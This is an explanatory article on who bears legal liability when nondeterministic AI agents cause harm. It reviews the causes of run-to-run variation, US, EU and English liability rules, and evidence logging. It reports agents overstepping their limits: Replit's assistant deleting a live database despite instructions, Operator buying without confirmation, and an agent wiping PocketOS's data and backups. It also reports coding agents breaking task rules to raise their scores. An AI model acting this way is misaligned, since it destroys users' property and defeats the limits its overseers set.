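# Assigning liability for harms caused by nondeterministic AI agents

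## Why agents act differently each time, and the basic rules of liability

Liability for harm caused by a nondeterministic AI agent is the question of who, if anyone, must pay when an AI system acting on its own injures somebody, even though the same system would probably do nothing wrong if given the same instruction again. An AI agent is software that pairs a language model (a program trained to produce text) with tools for tasks such as searching files, sending messages, making payments or operating equipment. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) gives booking a trip and drafting an insurance claim as typical jobs. An agent is nondeterministic if it can act differently when given the same instruction twice.

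The developer is the company that trains the model or builds the agent, and the deployer is the business that uses the agent in its own service or operations. Either may face a claim from a customer or from a third party, meaning a person who neither bought nor used the agent. A run is one execution of a task, from instruction to finish. The harm rate is the share of runs of a given task in which the agent causes a specified harm.

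Agents have already done things their users had forbidden or never approved. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions to leave it alone, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Product liability law developed around products like ladders and car axles, where an engineer can usually examine the broken part and an identical unit will behave in much the same way. An agent leaves no broken part to examine, and the injured person's lawyer may run it again a hundred times and prove little because it does the job properly every time.

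### Where the variation comes from

The most obvious source of variation is deliberate random sampling. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most probable token. An agent's actions are also text (the command that closes a valve is a short string of tokens), so a different pick can mean a different action. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) documents this in a document-search system in use at a company, where running the same query twice can lead to different searches and a different answer.

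Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, because the software then always picks the most likely token. Identical inputs still often give different outputs because of how computers do arithmetic. Computers keep only a limited number of digits and round as they go, so the order of the additions affects the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds the numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no single user can see or control. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, identifies varying batch size as the main reason commercial AI services give different answers at temperature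 zero.

The company tested the explanation by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the answers gave Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and the other 8 with "New York City". The engineers then rewrote the arithmetic routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds on standard software took 42 seconds on the faster of two repaired versions. A developer that controls its own servers can therefore remove this source of variation if it accepts slower responses.

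Answers can also vary for numerical reasons other than batching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that even when requests were sent one at a time, so that batches could not vary, answers could differ if the server reused stored computations from an earlier prompt, a common way to save time. The number and version of the graphics processors also matter, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

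The agent's environment also varies between runs. A website may load slowly on one run and quickly on the next, a file may have moved, or another user may have changed a record. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) names tool execution and timing as possible sources of variation alongside sampling. The agent itself may also change without its deployer knowing. A business that rents a model over the internet can fix the model's name, but the provider can alter the software build or the routing behind that name at any time, as *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) points out. Vague instructions make the variation worse. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) examines why an agent that operates a computer succeeds once and then fails on an unchanged repeat, and attributes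 this partly to how the user specified the task.

Small differences between runs tend to grow during a long task, because everything the agent has written and seen so far feeds into its next step. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs of coding agents. In one example, two runs of the same agent at temperature zero matched for 93 tokens. At the 94th, one began a sentence about searching for a particular piece of code and the other began a sentence about checking the source code in general. The first run then looked in a single file, inserted its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and solved the problem. In their data, the first difference between two runs typically came within the first 1% of the text.

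The longer an agent runs, the more likely it is to depart from the expected path at least once. If each step has the same chance p of a deviation, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one deviation in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An agent with a 1% chance of deviating at each step would therefore deviate in about 39% of 50-step runs (1 − 0.99^50).

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, treats the formula as a useful null model that the evidence has not confirmed, since failures cluster at particular stages and one misstep can make the next more likely. In one test it describes, models ran a simulated vending-machine business over very long periods. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that broke down and rarely recovered. If that pattern is general, an agent's average performance is a poor guide to its worst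 runs, which are the ones that end in a lawsuit. The 39% is also the chance of any deviation, which need not be an error, let alone a harm, and most deviations may be trivial.

### How far identical runs differ in practice

In 2026, several groups measured how much agents' behavior varies by giving them the same task many times. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, put 200 questions to agents built on four models, ten times each, for 8,000 runs in all. Each question required the agent to find and combine information from several documents. Across ten runs of the same question, an agent followed an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model.

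Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, isolated the variation that comes from the model by using simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. The study ran six models on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Across 1,140 runs, the agents mostly used the same tools in the same order, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical sequences. The inputs they gave those tools varied more (0.69), and their closing messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Differences in inputs had no measurable effect on whether the agent got the task right, but differences in the tool sequence were associated with failure. Agents were correct 90.2% of the time where the sequence was stable and 61.2% where it was unstable. The models were older and the tools were much tidier than real software, so the figures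 should not be applied to current products. The contrast between harmless and harmful variation seems more likely to hold.

Newer models are still inconsistent. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026, running each task five times and setting the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate, so an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Scores were low throughout, on both customer-service and open-ended research tasks. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that more capable models have more ways to solve a problem, and so more ways to vary between runs.

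These experiments mostly measure success and failure, and a failed task is usually only an inconvenience. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also counted rule-breaking, which is closer to what a court would care about. They had three coding agents, each on two models, improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each pairing 52 times with the same data, instructions, budget and type of machine. In 10 of the 312 runs, the agent broke the task's rules about data, for example by training on a file reserved for checking results. Two of the six pairings never did so, and the worst did it in 5 of its 52 runs. The seven highest scores in the study came from runs that broke the rules, so a customer who looked only at scores would have preferred those runs.

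### Varying, unpredictable and unsafe

A nondeterministic agent can be safe. Nobody is harmed if it words its emails differently each week, as Yagubyan's agents did. The total number of accidents an agent causes can also be predictable, which is what matters to an insurer. If a developer knows that its agent causes a certain accident in 40 of every 10,000 runs, it can forecast the yearly total fairly well, even though it cannot predict which runs will cause the accident.

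A deterministic agent can still surprise its maker. The repaired server at Thinking Machines gave the same answer 1,000 times, but nobody could have predicted that answer, and a slightly different question might have produced a completely different one. Rabanser and colleagues found that many models still lose accuracy when a user merely rephrases an instruction. An agent can also be wrong every time. The Claude model was one of the two most consistent of the four in Mehta's experiment, yet 61% of its errors came on questions where it followed much the same path in every run and still got the answer wrong. Rabanser and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that an agent could be consistent and well calibrated while pursuing goals that conflict with what its user wants. They also keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average would hide the danger of an agent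 that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the remaining 1%.

Forcing an agent to be deterministic would thus improve safety less than one might hope. Conditions differ from one job to the next, and a deterministic agent would still fail under some of them, and fail again whenever they recurred. Determinism would mainly help whoever had to investigate a failure. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that a developer may currently be unable to tell whether a failure reflects a genuine defect, an accident of sampling, something in the environment, or a mixture. Engineers use "defect" loosely in this context to mean any fault worth fixing, but liability law defines the term, and a claim can depend on that definition.

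### Negligence, strict liability and the three kinds of defect

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets an injured person claim compensation even from someone with whom they have no contract. Under negligence, its most general rule, a person or company is liable for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show what the defendant should have done and that not doing it caused the harm. Strict liability doesn't require proof of a failure to take reasonable care. As Gabison and Xian explain, US courts usually apply negligence to harm from services and strict liability to harm from defective products, and software has features of both services and products.

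In the United States, tort law is mostly state law and differs from one state to another, so writers who want a common starting point turn to the Restatements. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors, drafts and publishes these organised summaries of areas of judge-made law. A Restatement binds nobody until a court or legislature adopts its rules, but courts do so often enough that it can reshape the law. The best-known example is section 402A of the Second Restatement, from the mid-1960s, which made sellers liable for defective and unreasonably dangerous products even if they had taken all possible care and even if the injured user had bought nothing from them. Most states later adopted it, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an online casebook for law students.

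The 1998 product liability volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* supersedes section 402A. Under its section 1, anyone in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products is liable for defective ones, "for harm to persons or property caused by the defect". The wording does not limit claims to buyers or users, which matters to third parties. Section 2 sets out three categories of defect and applies to the product as it was "at the time of sale or distribution".

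Under section 2(a), a product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised" in preparing and marketing it. An example is one cracked bottle in an otherwise sound batch. Under section 2(b), a product is defective in design when "the adoption of a reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and leaving that design out "renders the product not reasonably safe". An example is a design that makes the glass of every bottle too thin. Under section 2(c), a product is defective "because of inadequate instructions or warnings" when reasonable ones could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and their absence leaves the product not reasonably safe. An example is a sound, sensibly designed bottle whose label doesn't warn that it will burst if its contents freeze.

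The category of defect decides what the claimant has to prove, as the Texas Supreme Court explained in *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007, reprinted by CALI). The rear axle assembly of a nearly new pickup truck had come apart, and the parties disputed whether this caused the owner's crash or resulted from it. The jury found a manufacturing defect and awarded $215,380. The court ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the jury whether the truck deviated from Ford's own specifications. Without that question, the court reasoned, a jury might compensate the owner for a design flaw even if he hadn't proved that a safer alternative existed, as Texas requires in design cases.

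Strict liability for products is therefore less strict than its name suggests. The claimant must always prove a defect, and only the rule on manufacturing defects ignores how careful the maker was. The rules on design and warnings use the words "foreseeable" and "reasonable", so a court applying them asks much of what it would ask in a negligence case. Gabison and Xian note this resemblance for design defects. The requirement to show a reasonable alternative design has also been controversial, partly because it seems to make the injured person find one. A stricter form of liability requires no defect and makes whoever carries on an activity pay for the harm it causes. US courts apply it to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

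### The open valve

An invented example shows how these rules apply to an agent whose behaviour varies. A developer sells a building-maintenance agent to property managers, who are the deployers. Once a week, the agent receives the same instruction in each building, to flush the pipes and shut everything off afterwards. It runs a million times a year across about 19,000 buildings. In 40 of every 10,000 runs, it leaves a valve open and floods a neighbour, a third party, who suffers $5,000 of damage. At one run a week, this rate of one in 250 means that the average building causes a flood about every five years.

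The developer could have reduced the harm rate in two ways. A software check, which reads the valve's position after each run and closes it if necessary, would cut the rate to 25 in 10,000 and cost $2 million a year. A hardware interlock, a device on the valve that shuts it regardless of the agent's command, would cut the rate to 10 in 10,000 and cost $6 million a year. The yearly harm is the number of runs times the harm rate times the damage per flood, so for the agent as sold it is 1,000,000 × 0.004 × $5,000, or $20 million.

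| Design | Floods per 10,000 runs | Floods a year | Harm a year | Cost of the safeguard a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent as sold | 40 | 4,000 | $20 million | none |
| With software check | 25 | 2,500 | $12.5 million | $2 million |
| With hardware interlock | 10 | 1,000 | $5 million | $6 million |

The example assumes that everyone knows these rates, which in real life somebody would have to establish by running the agent many times.

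A flooded neighbour suing in negligence would argue that a careful developer would have fitted one of the safeguards, or that a careful property manager would have sent someone to look at the valve. In a product liability claim, the neighbour could argue that the open valve was a departure from the intended design, since the developer did not intend the agent to flood buildings. The neighbour could instead accept that the agent worked as designed but argue that the design should have included the check or the interlock. A court would then weigh the cost of each safeguard against the harm it prevents. The neighbour could also argue that the developer never told the property managers about the 40 in 10,000. If strict liability applied without requiring a defect, the neighbour would have to show little more than that the agent left the valve open and the water did the damage.

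Even with the interlock, 1,000 floods still happen each year. A neighbour flooded by an agent that already had the interlock would find it much harder to identify a better design, and might recover nothing unless a court treated the single bad run as a defect in itself or required no defect.

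## Deciding which law applies and who can be sued

Before anyone argues about software checks and interlocks, the flooded neighbour's lawyer has to work out which claims are available and whom to sue. The neighbour can claim under strict product liability only if the agent counts as a product. Tort law does not compensate certain kinds of loss, however badly the agent behaved. The developer and the property manager will each have reasons why the other should pay.

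### Whether an agent is a product

American courts built product liability around physical objects. Section 402A of the Second Restatement gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but doesn't define the term. The 1998 Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption", and includes other things, such as electricity, if they are distributed and used in a similar enough way. An agent that runs on its developer's servers doesn't fit this definition easily. The property manager never holds a copy and pays monthly, and the developer may change the agent overnight. A bill in the US Senate, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products, but for now the courts decide case by case.

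The best-known ruling on generative AI came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, where a mother sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to chatbot characters on the Character.AI app, and died moments after a last exchange with one of them. The defendants argued that the app was a service and that its output was speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage a court must assume that the claimant's allegations are true, so she decided only that the claims were legally possible.

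US courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products. A video cassette is a product, for example, but the story on it is not. Judge Conway applied this distinction to software, drawing on *Brookes v. Lyft*, a 2022 Florida case in which a Lyft driver had hit the claimant. The claimant blamed the app for distracting the driver, and the trial court treated it as a product because the complaint was about the app itself, not any idea in it. Some of the allegations by Sewell's mother concerned content, such as sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. Others concerned design, including the lack of age checks, the lack of any way for users to exclude indecent material, and characters that imitated human mannerisms. The judge held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She reasoned that the harmful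 conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

*Garcia* remains a trial court ruling. The judge refused in July 2025 to certify it for early appeal, according to National Law Review, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, groups it with rulings that let users sue social media companies over the design of their platforms. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features. Negligence does not require a product, so the verdict did not settle whether the platforms are products. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California courts should classify them that way. Defendants still dispute product classification. Google, sued over another user's suicide, argued in May 2026 that product liability is unsuited to a chatbot's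 "dynamic outputs", according to Mealey's' *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

In all these cases, words or images on a screen affected people's minds, but an agent that closes a valve does not affect anyone's mind. Courts keep ideas out of product liability largely because liability for ideas would threaten free expression, and that reason doesn't seem to apply when the output is a command to a machine. Even for the chatbot, Judge Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. On this view, the building agent is much closer to the Lyft app than to a film.

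*Garcia* separates design features from outputs, and an action is an output. A judge can examine a missing age check because it is the same for every user on every day, but the agent left the valve open on one run. If the neighbour says only that the agent left the valve open that week, the developer can argue, as Google did, that this was a changeable output and not a feature of the product. The neighbour can answer by pointing to something permanent, such as the absence of a software check. That probably satisfies *Garcia*, but it turns the case into a dispute about design, with the accompanying burden of proof.

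Whether the law treats an agent as a product can also depend on small details of how a deployer connects it. Suppose the agent can't control the valve and instead messages the caretaker that it is shut when it is open. The caretaker goes home and the flat floods. The model may have made the same mistake, but the harm now results from information that a person believed. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court refused to treat a mushroom encyclopedia as a product after readers who relied on it ate poisonous mushrooms. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products, because pilots use a chart as a technical tool, much like a compass. The agent's message looks more like the chart, while general plumbing advice looks more like the encyclopedia, and many agents provide both in one run.

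A neighbour who loses this argument would no longer have the strict liability claims, most importantly the one for a manufacturing defect, but can still sue in negligence. Florida law, as Judge Conway applied it, imposes a duty of care on anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others that they can control.

### When the loss is only financial

Office agents often cause harm that, unlike water coming through a ceiling, isn't ordinary property damage. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Nobody was hurt and no equipment broke. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It had been doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, according to Hackread's *Cursor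 AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*. Jer Crane, the company's founder, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single command to its hosting provider, Railway, removed the database and the backups stored with it. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss.

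In the United States, the economic loss rule often bars tort claims for purely financial harm like this. Part of the rule concerns products that damage only themselves. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court held that companies that had chartered oil tankers could not recover in tort for defective turbines, because the turbines had damaged nothing else. The court reasoned that a buyer whose product doesn't work has a contract, in which it can bargain over price and risk. Tort law covers damage to people and other property, and the financial losses that follow from it. The neighbour can therefore claim for ruined floors and for rent lost while the flat dries out.

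PocketOS's position depends on whether data is property. If it is, the agent destroyed something other than itself and the outage costs resulted from that damage; otherwise, the company has lost only time and money. US law has not settled this, partly because many of the relevant rules refer to tangible property. Some states also apply the economic loss rule more broadly between businesses that have a contract, on the view that they should have dealt with the risk in the contract. Software contracts commonly limit the provider's liability to the fees the customer has paid, which may be a tiny part of the loss.

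The rental firms that could not see their bookings are worse off, because they had no contract with Cursor or Anthropic. Courts usually deny compensation for financial losses without injury or property damage to people who have no contract with the defendant, because they fear that liability would have no clear limit. In 2019, the California Supreme Court rejected such claims from businesses near Los Angeles that had lost customers after a gas leak drove residents out of the area. The rental firms would have to claim against PocketOS under their contract with it, and PocketOS would have to claim against its own suppliers. Any of these contracts could limit liability. The rule against recovering purely financial losses has exceptions, such as fraud, and its breadth varies by state. But people harmed when an agent wipes records or orders the wrong goods will often have only a contract claim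 or no claim at all.

### Claims against the developer, the deployer and the user

An agent may have two developers, one that trains the model and one that builds the agent around it. In the PocketOS case, these were Anthropic and Cursor. A claimant can sue either company for negligence, such as inadequate testing, and can add product liability claims if the agent is a product. The company that sells the finished agent is the more natural target because the model supplier can argue that it only provided a part.

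*Garcia* offers some guidance on that argument, because the claim against Google treated it as a component maker. Under the Restatement rule that the judge applied, a component maker is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially took part in building the component into the product and this made the product defective. The judge let the claim proceed because the complaint alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app's design and supplied computing services without which the app could not exist. The judge contrasted these allegations with a case in which another court had found it insufficient that a car-seat maker designed its seats together with the car's manufacturer. By analogy, a company that merely sells access to a general-purpose model has a fair defence, and one that helps to tune the model for operating valves has a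 weaker one. The judge also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly assisted the wrongdoing, based partly on allegations about its own employees' research into the dangers, so a supplier's internal safety tests may become evidence against it.

The deployer does not usually sell the agent, so strict product liability does not normally apply to it. The claim against it is negligence in choosing the agent, granting its powers or supervising it. The PocketOS incident shows how much can depend on these choices and on companies that made no AI. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane emphasised Railway's system more than the model's behaviour. Railway's interface let one command erase the data and its backups without asking for confirmation, and access credentials with broad permissions let the agent reach live storage from staging. A lawyer for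 Cursor would ask why the agent could access such a credential.

The user is the person who instructs the agent, often an employee of the deployer. A user may be careless in wording the task or in letting the agent continue after something has visibly gone wrong. If an employee is negligent in the course of the job, the employer is liable under the ordinary rule of vicarious liability, even if it chose, trained and supervised that person well.

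Some lawyers would extend vicarious liability to the acts of AI agents. A property manager pays when its caretaker negligently leaves a valve open, and it seems odd that replacing the caretaker with software should reduce what the neighbour can claim. This approach suits nondeterministic agents particularly well because a court judges the caretaker's particular lapse and does not excuse it even if the caretaker closed the valve the previous 249 times. With an agent, the court would ask whether a careful person doing that job would have left the valve open, and how often the agent causes harm would hardly matter.

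Vicarious liability is hard to apply to AI agents because it holds one party responsible for a wrong that someone else committed, and software is not a person that can commit one. The American Law Institute's 2006 Restatement on agency describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A legislature could create an equivalent rule for AI agents, but it would have to say how to judge conduct that has no human counterpart. The rule would also make the deployer liable first, even though the deployer usually cannot repair the model.

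Where several parties are at fault, most US states let the jury divide responsibility in percentages and reduce the claimant's damages by the claimant's own share. Some states then apply several liability, under which each defendant pays only its own share. Others apply joint and several liability, under which the claimant can collect the whole award from any defendant, which must then try to recover the excess from the others. Suppose a jury values the flood damage at $5,000 and puts 60% of the fault on the developer, 30% on the property manager and 10% on the neighbour, who heard the water and waited an hour before calling anyone.

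| Situation | Developer pays | Property manager pays | Neighbour bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies can pay | $3,000 | $1,500 | $500 |
| Developer is bankrupt, several liability | $0 | $1,500 | $3,500 |
| Developer is bankrupt, joint and several liability | $0 | $4,500 | $500 |
| Both can pay, but the manager has promised to indemnify the developer | $0 in the end | $4,500 in the end | $500 |

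An indemnity, as in the last row, is one company's promise to cover what another has to pay. The neighbour can still sue the developer, but the indemnity determines who bears the cost after the lawsuit. A large developer can shift much of its exposure by offering the same terms to every customer. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights objected in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to deployers, which are often less able to identify risks or prevent harm. An indemnity is also worth only what the company giving it can pay, and a small property manager may be unable to pay for a thousand floods.

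### "The AI did it on its own"

It usually doesn't matter to liability that a company never told the agent to leave the valve open. A negligence claim concerns what the company did beforehand, including how it tested the agent and what it allowed the agent to do, while a product claim concerns what the product was like. The lack of an instruction would help the company only if the agent were an independent party that could take the blame, as a burglar who opened the valve might, but the law treats the agent as a tool.

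Assembly Bill 316 added section 1714.46 (2025) to California's Civil Code, effective 1 January 2026. The section bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". It therefore covers developers, deployers and users. The Civil Code's definition of AI includes machine-based systems whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", which easily covers agents.

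The bar is narrow, as Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* observes. It creates no new right to sue and makes nobody strictly liable. The neighbour must still prove negligence or a defect. The defendant keeps every other defence, and can offer evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. In the valve case, the developer could try to prove that a pipe had burst before the agent acted, or that the manager had switched off an alarm.

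A developer could come close to making the barred argument, that the agent acted on its own, by claiming that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The foreseeability defence is permitted, but it requires evidence about what the developer knew or could have found out. Courts generally ask only whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and a developer that knows how often its agent causes a kind of harm can foresee it. The defence is stronger when a person's own decision comes between the AI and the harm. OpenAI used it in a Florida case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

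### The European Union's revised directive

The EU has answered through legislation several questions that American courts are still working through. *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability directive and keeps its basic principle of strict liability for defective products. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Information itself is not a product, so the EU also distinguishes products from content, and the agent that misinforms the caretaker could raise the same dispute there.

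Only natural persons can claim under the Directive. It covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It covers damage to property other than the defective product itself, unless the owner uses that property exclusively for professional purposes. It also covers the destruction or corruption of data that is not used for professional purposes. A neighbour whose home floods can claim, but a company that owns the shop below cannot. Someone who loses family photographs to a faulty agent can claim the cost of recovering them. A European company in PocketOS's position could not claim, because it is not a natural person and its data was professional, so it would have to rely on its contracts and national law.

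A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court looks at all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presented the product, its foreseeable use, the effect of other products connected to it, cybersecurity requirements, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. An agent can also act differently from one run to the next without having learned anything, and the preamble's reasoning seems to apply to that variation too. The court may also consider the product as it was when it left the manufacturer's control, but an agent running on the developer's own servers may never leave that control. A product is not defective merely because a better one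 was released later.

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but disclosure orders and presumptions make this considerably easier. Someone who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. For an agent, that evidence could include the log of the harmful run and the developer's test results. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary circumstances caused the harm. It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that defect typically causes.

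Another presumption, which could matter most for AI, applies when a claimant still faces excessive difficulty proving the case even after disclosure, especially because of technical complexity. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. If an agent fails to close a valve and causes a flood, that looks like an obvious malfunction, but a developer might argue that an occasional failure is within what people are entitled to expect.

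A manufacturer is not liable if it never put the product on the market, if the defect probably arose later, if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, or if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The second defence is of little use to most agent developers because it does not cover defects caused by software, updates or missing safety updates that remain within the manufacturer's control. The last would not help a developer that could have found the flood rate by running the agent ten thousand times. Member states may also remove the last defence, so it may not be available in every country.

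Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person can sue the manufacturer and, in some cases, component makers, so a model supplier may be liable alongside the company that built the agent. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue its importer or authorised representative. Parties liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and they cannot exclude their liability to the injured person by contract. A deployer's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person, although the injured person's own fault may. The Directive does not cover deployers unless they substantially modify the product. The EU proposed a separate directive on fault-based liability for AI but dropped it, so claims against deployers depend on each country's general law.

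The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* states that the rules apply only to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An agent already on sale by then stays under the 1985 rules, and it may be hard to say when a developer has updated an old agent so much that it becomes a new product. Member states must write the Directive into national law by the same date, because a directive binds governments and works through the statutes they pass. Germany's cabinet approved a bill for this in December 2025. If a state is late, a claimant cannot sue a private company on the Directive alone, though national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as the wording allows.

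### English law

English law has no equivalent statute, and few AI cases have reached its courts. The nearest thing to guidance is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce. The taskforce is a group of judges, barristers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. It published the final version on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The taskforce defines AI as "technology that is autonomous" and concludes that existing law can deal with it, mostly through contracts between companies in a supply chain and otherwise through negligence.

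On this account, autonomy increases a company's exposure. As quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Because this test concerns the kind of act, it is irrelevant that nobody could have predicted a nondeterministic agent's particular run. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, adds that companies that build general-purpose models are unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of them, whereas a developer of a narrowly targeted application probably would be. On that reasoning, the maker of the building agent is more exposed than the supplier of its model.

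The taskforce rejects vicarious liability for the AI itself, for the same reason as in the United States, but the final version of its statement discusses non-delegable duties as a partial substitute. Examples are a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely and an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a body owing such a duty is likely to be liable if an AI causes harm that the body had a duty to prevent, even if using the AI was not negligent. The final version adds that courts could relax but-for causation where several parties' breaches each contributed to one harm, and that a claimant's own fault can reduce damages. The taskforce's example of such fault is a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing of hazards that another route would avoid.

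The largest gap is in strict liability. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes it for defective goods, and the taskforce thinks that AI supplied purely as software is unlikely to qualify. A tenant in Manchester whose flat floods because of a faulty agent that the landlord rents over the internet would probably have to prove negligence. If the developer had sold the same agent inside a control box, the tenant could rely on the 1987 Act. The Law Commission, the official body that recommends reforms of English law, is consulting in *Product liability* on how to update the law for the digital age. Responses are due by 14 January 2027.

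## Reconstructing the harmful run and measuring how often it happens

Whether the neighbour sues in Florida or in Germany, somebody has to find out what the agent did on the night of the flood and how often it does the same thing elsewhere. If the developer and the property manager kept records, these can show what happened that night. Measuring how often it happens requires many other runs, in a laboratory or in other buildings.

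### What to preserve

A useful log records all of the model's inputs and outputs. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists the prompts, outside material such as web pages, the model's reasoning and planned actions, and its final actions. It treats the complete inputs as necessary for reconstructing an incident. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, adds the settings, the definitions of the tools, the rule for when the agent stops, and the state of the environment. The settings may include a random seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its random choices. The same seed gives the same choices if the probabilities are also the same.

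| Record | In the valve case | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and surrounding software | The exact build that ran that night | Developer or its model supplier |
| Instructions | The developer's standing instructions and the weekly order to flush the pipes | Developer and property manager |
| Settings | Temperature, and the seed if there was one | Developer or its model supplier |
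| Tool calls and replies | Each command to a valve, the valve's answer, and any retries | Developer |
| State of the environment | Valve positions, water pressure, network delays | Property manager |
| Permissions and approvals | Which valves the agent could operate, and whether anyone confirmed the shutdown | Property manager |

A log's level of detail limits what investigators can reconstruct. A log that records only tool names would show that the agent sent a "close valve" command, but not that the valve was on the wrong floor. If the log merges retries, a command that failed twice and worked the third time looks like a single success.

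Logs can also be wrong. Khatchadourian's logs gave the temperature as zero for requests to Anthropic's models, but his software never sent that setting, so the models ran at the provider's default. When the software could not find a valid decision in an agent's answer, it filled in a default one, and the logs did not distinguish these from the agent's real decisions. He disclosed both problems, but a developer defending a lawsuit has less reason to look for such errors. The neighbour's expert should therefore ask for the requests as the server received them.

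### Why a replay may not reproduce the flood

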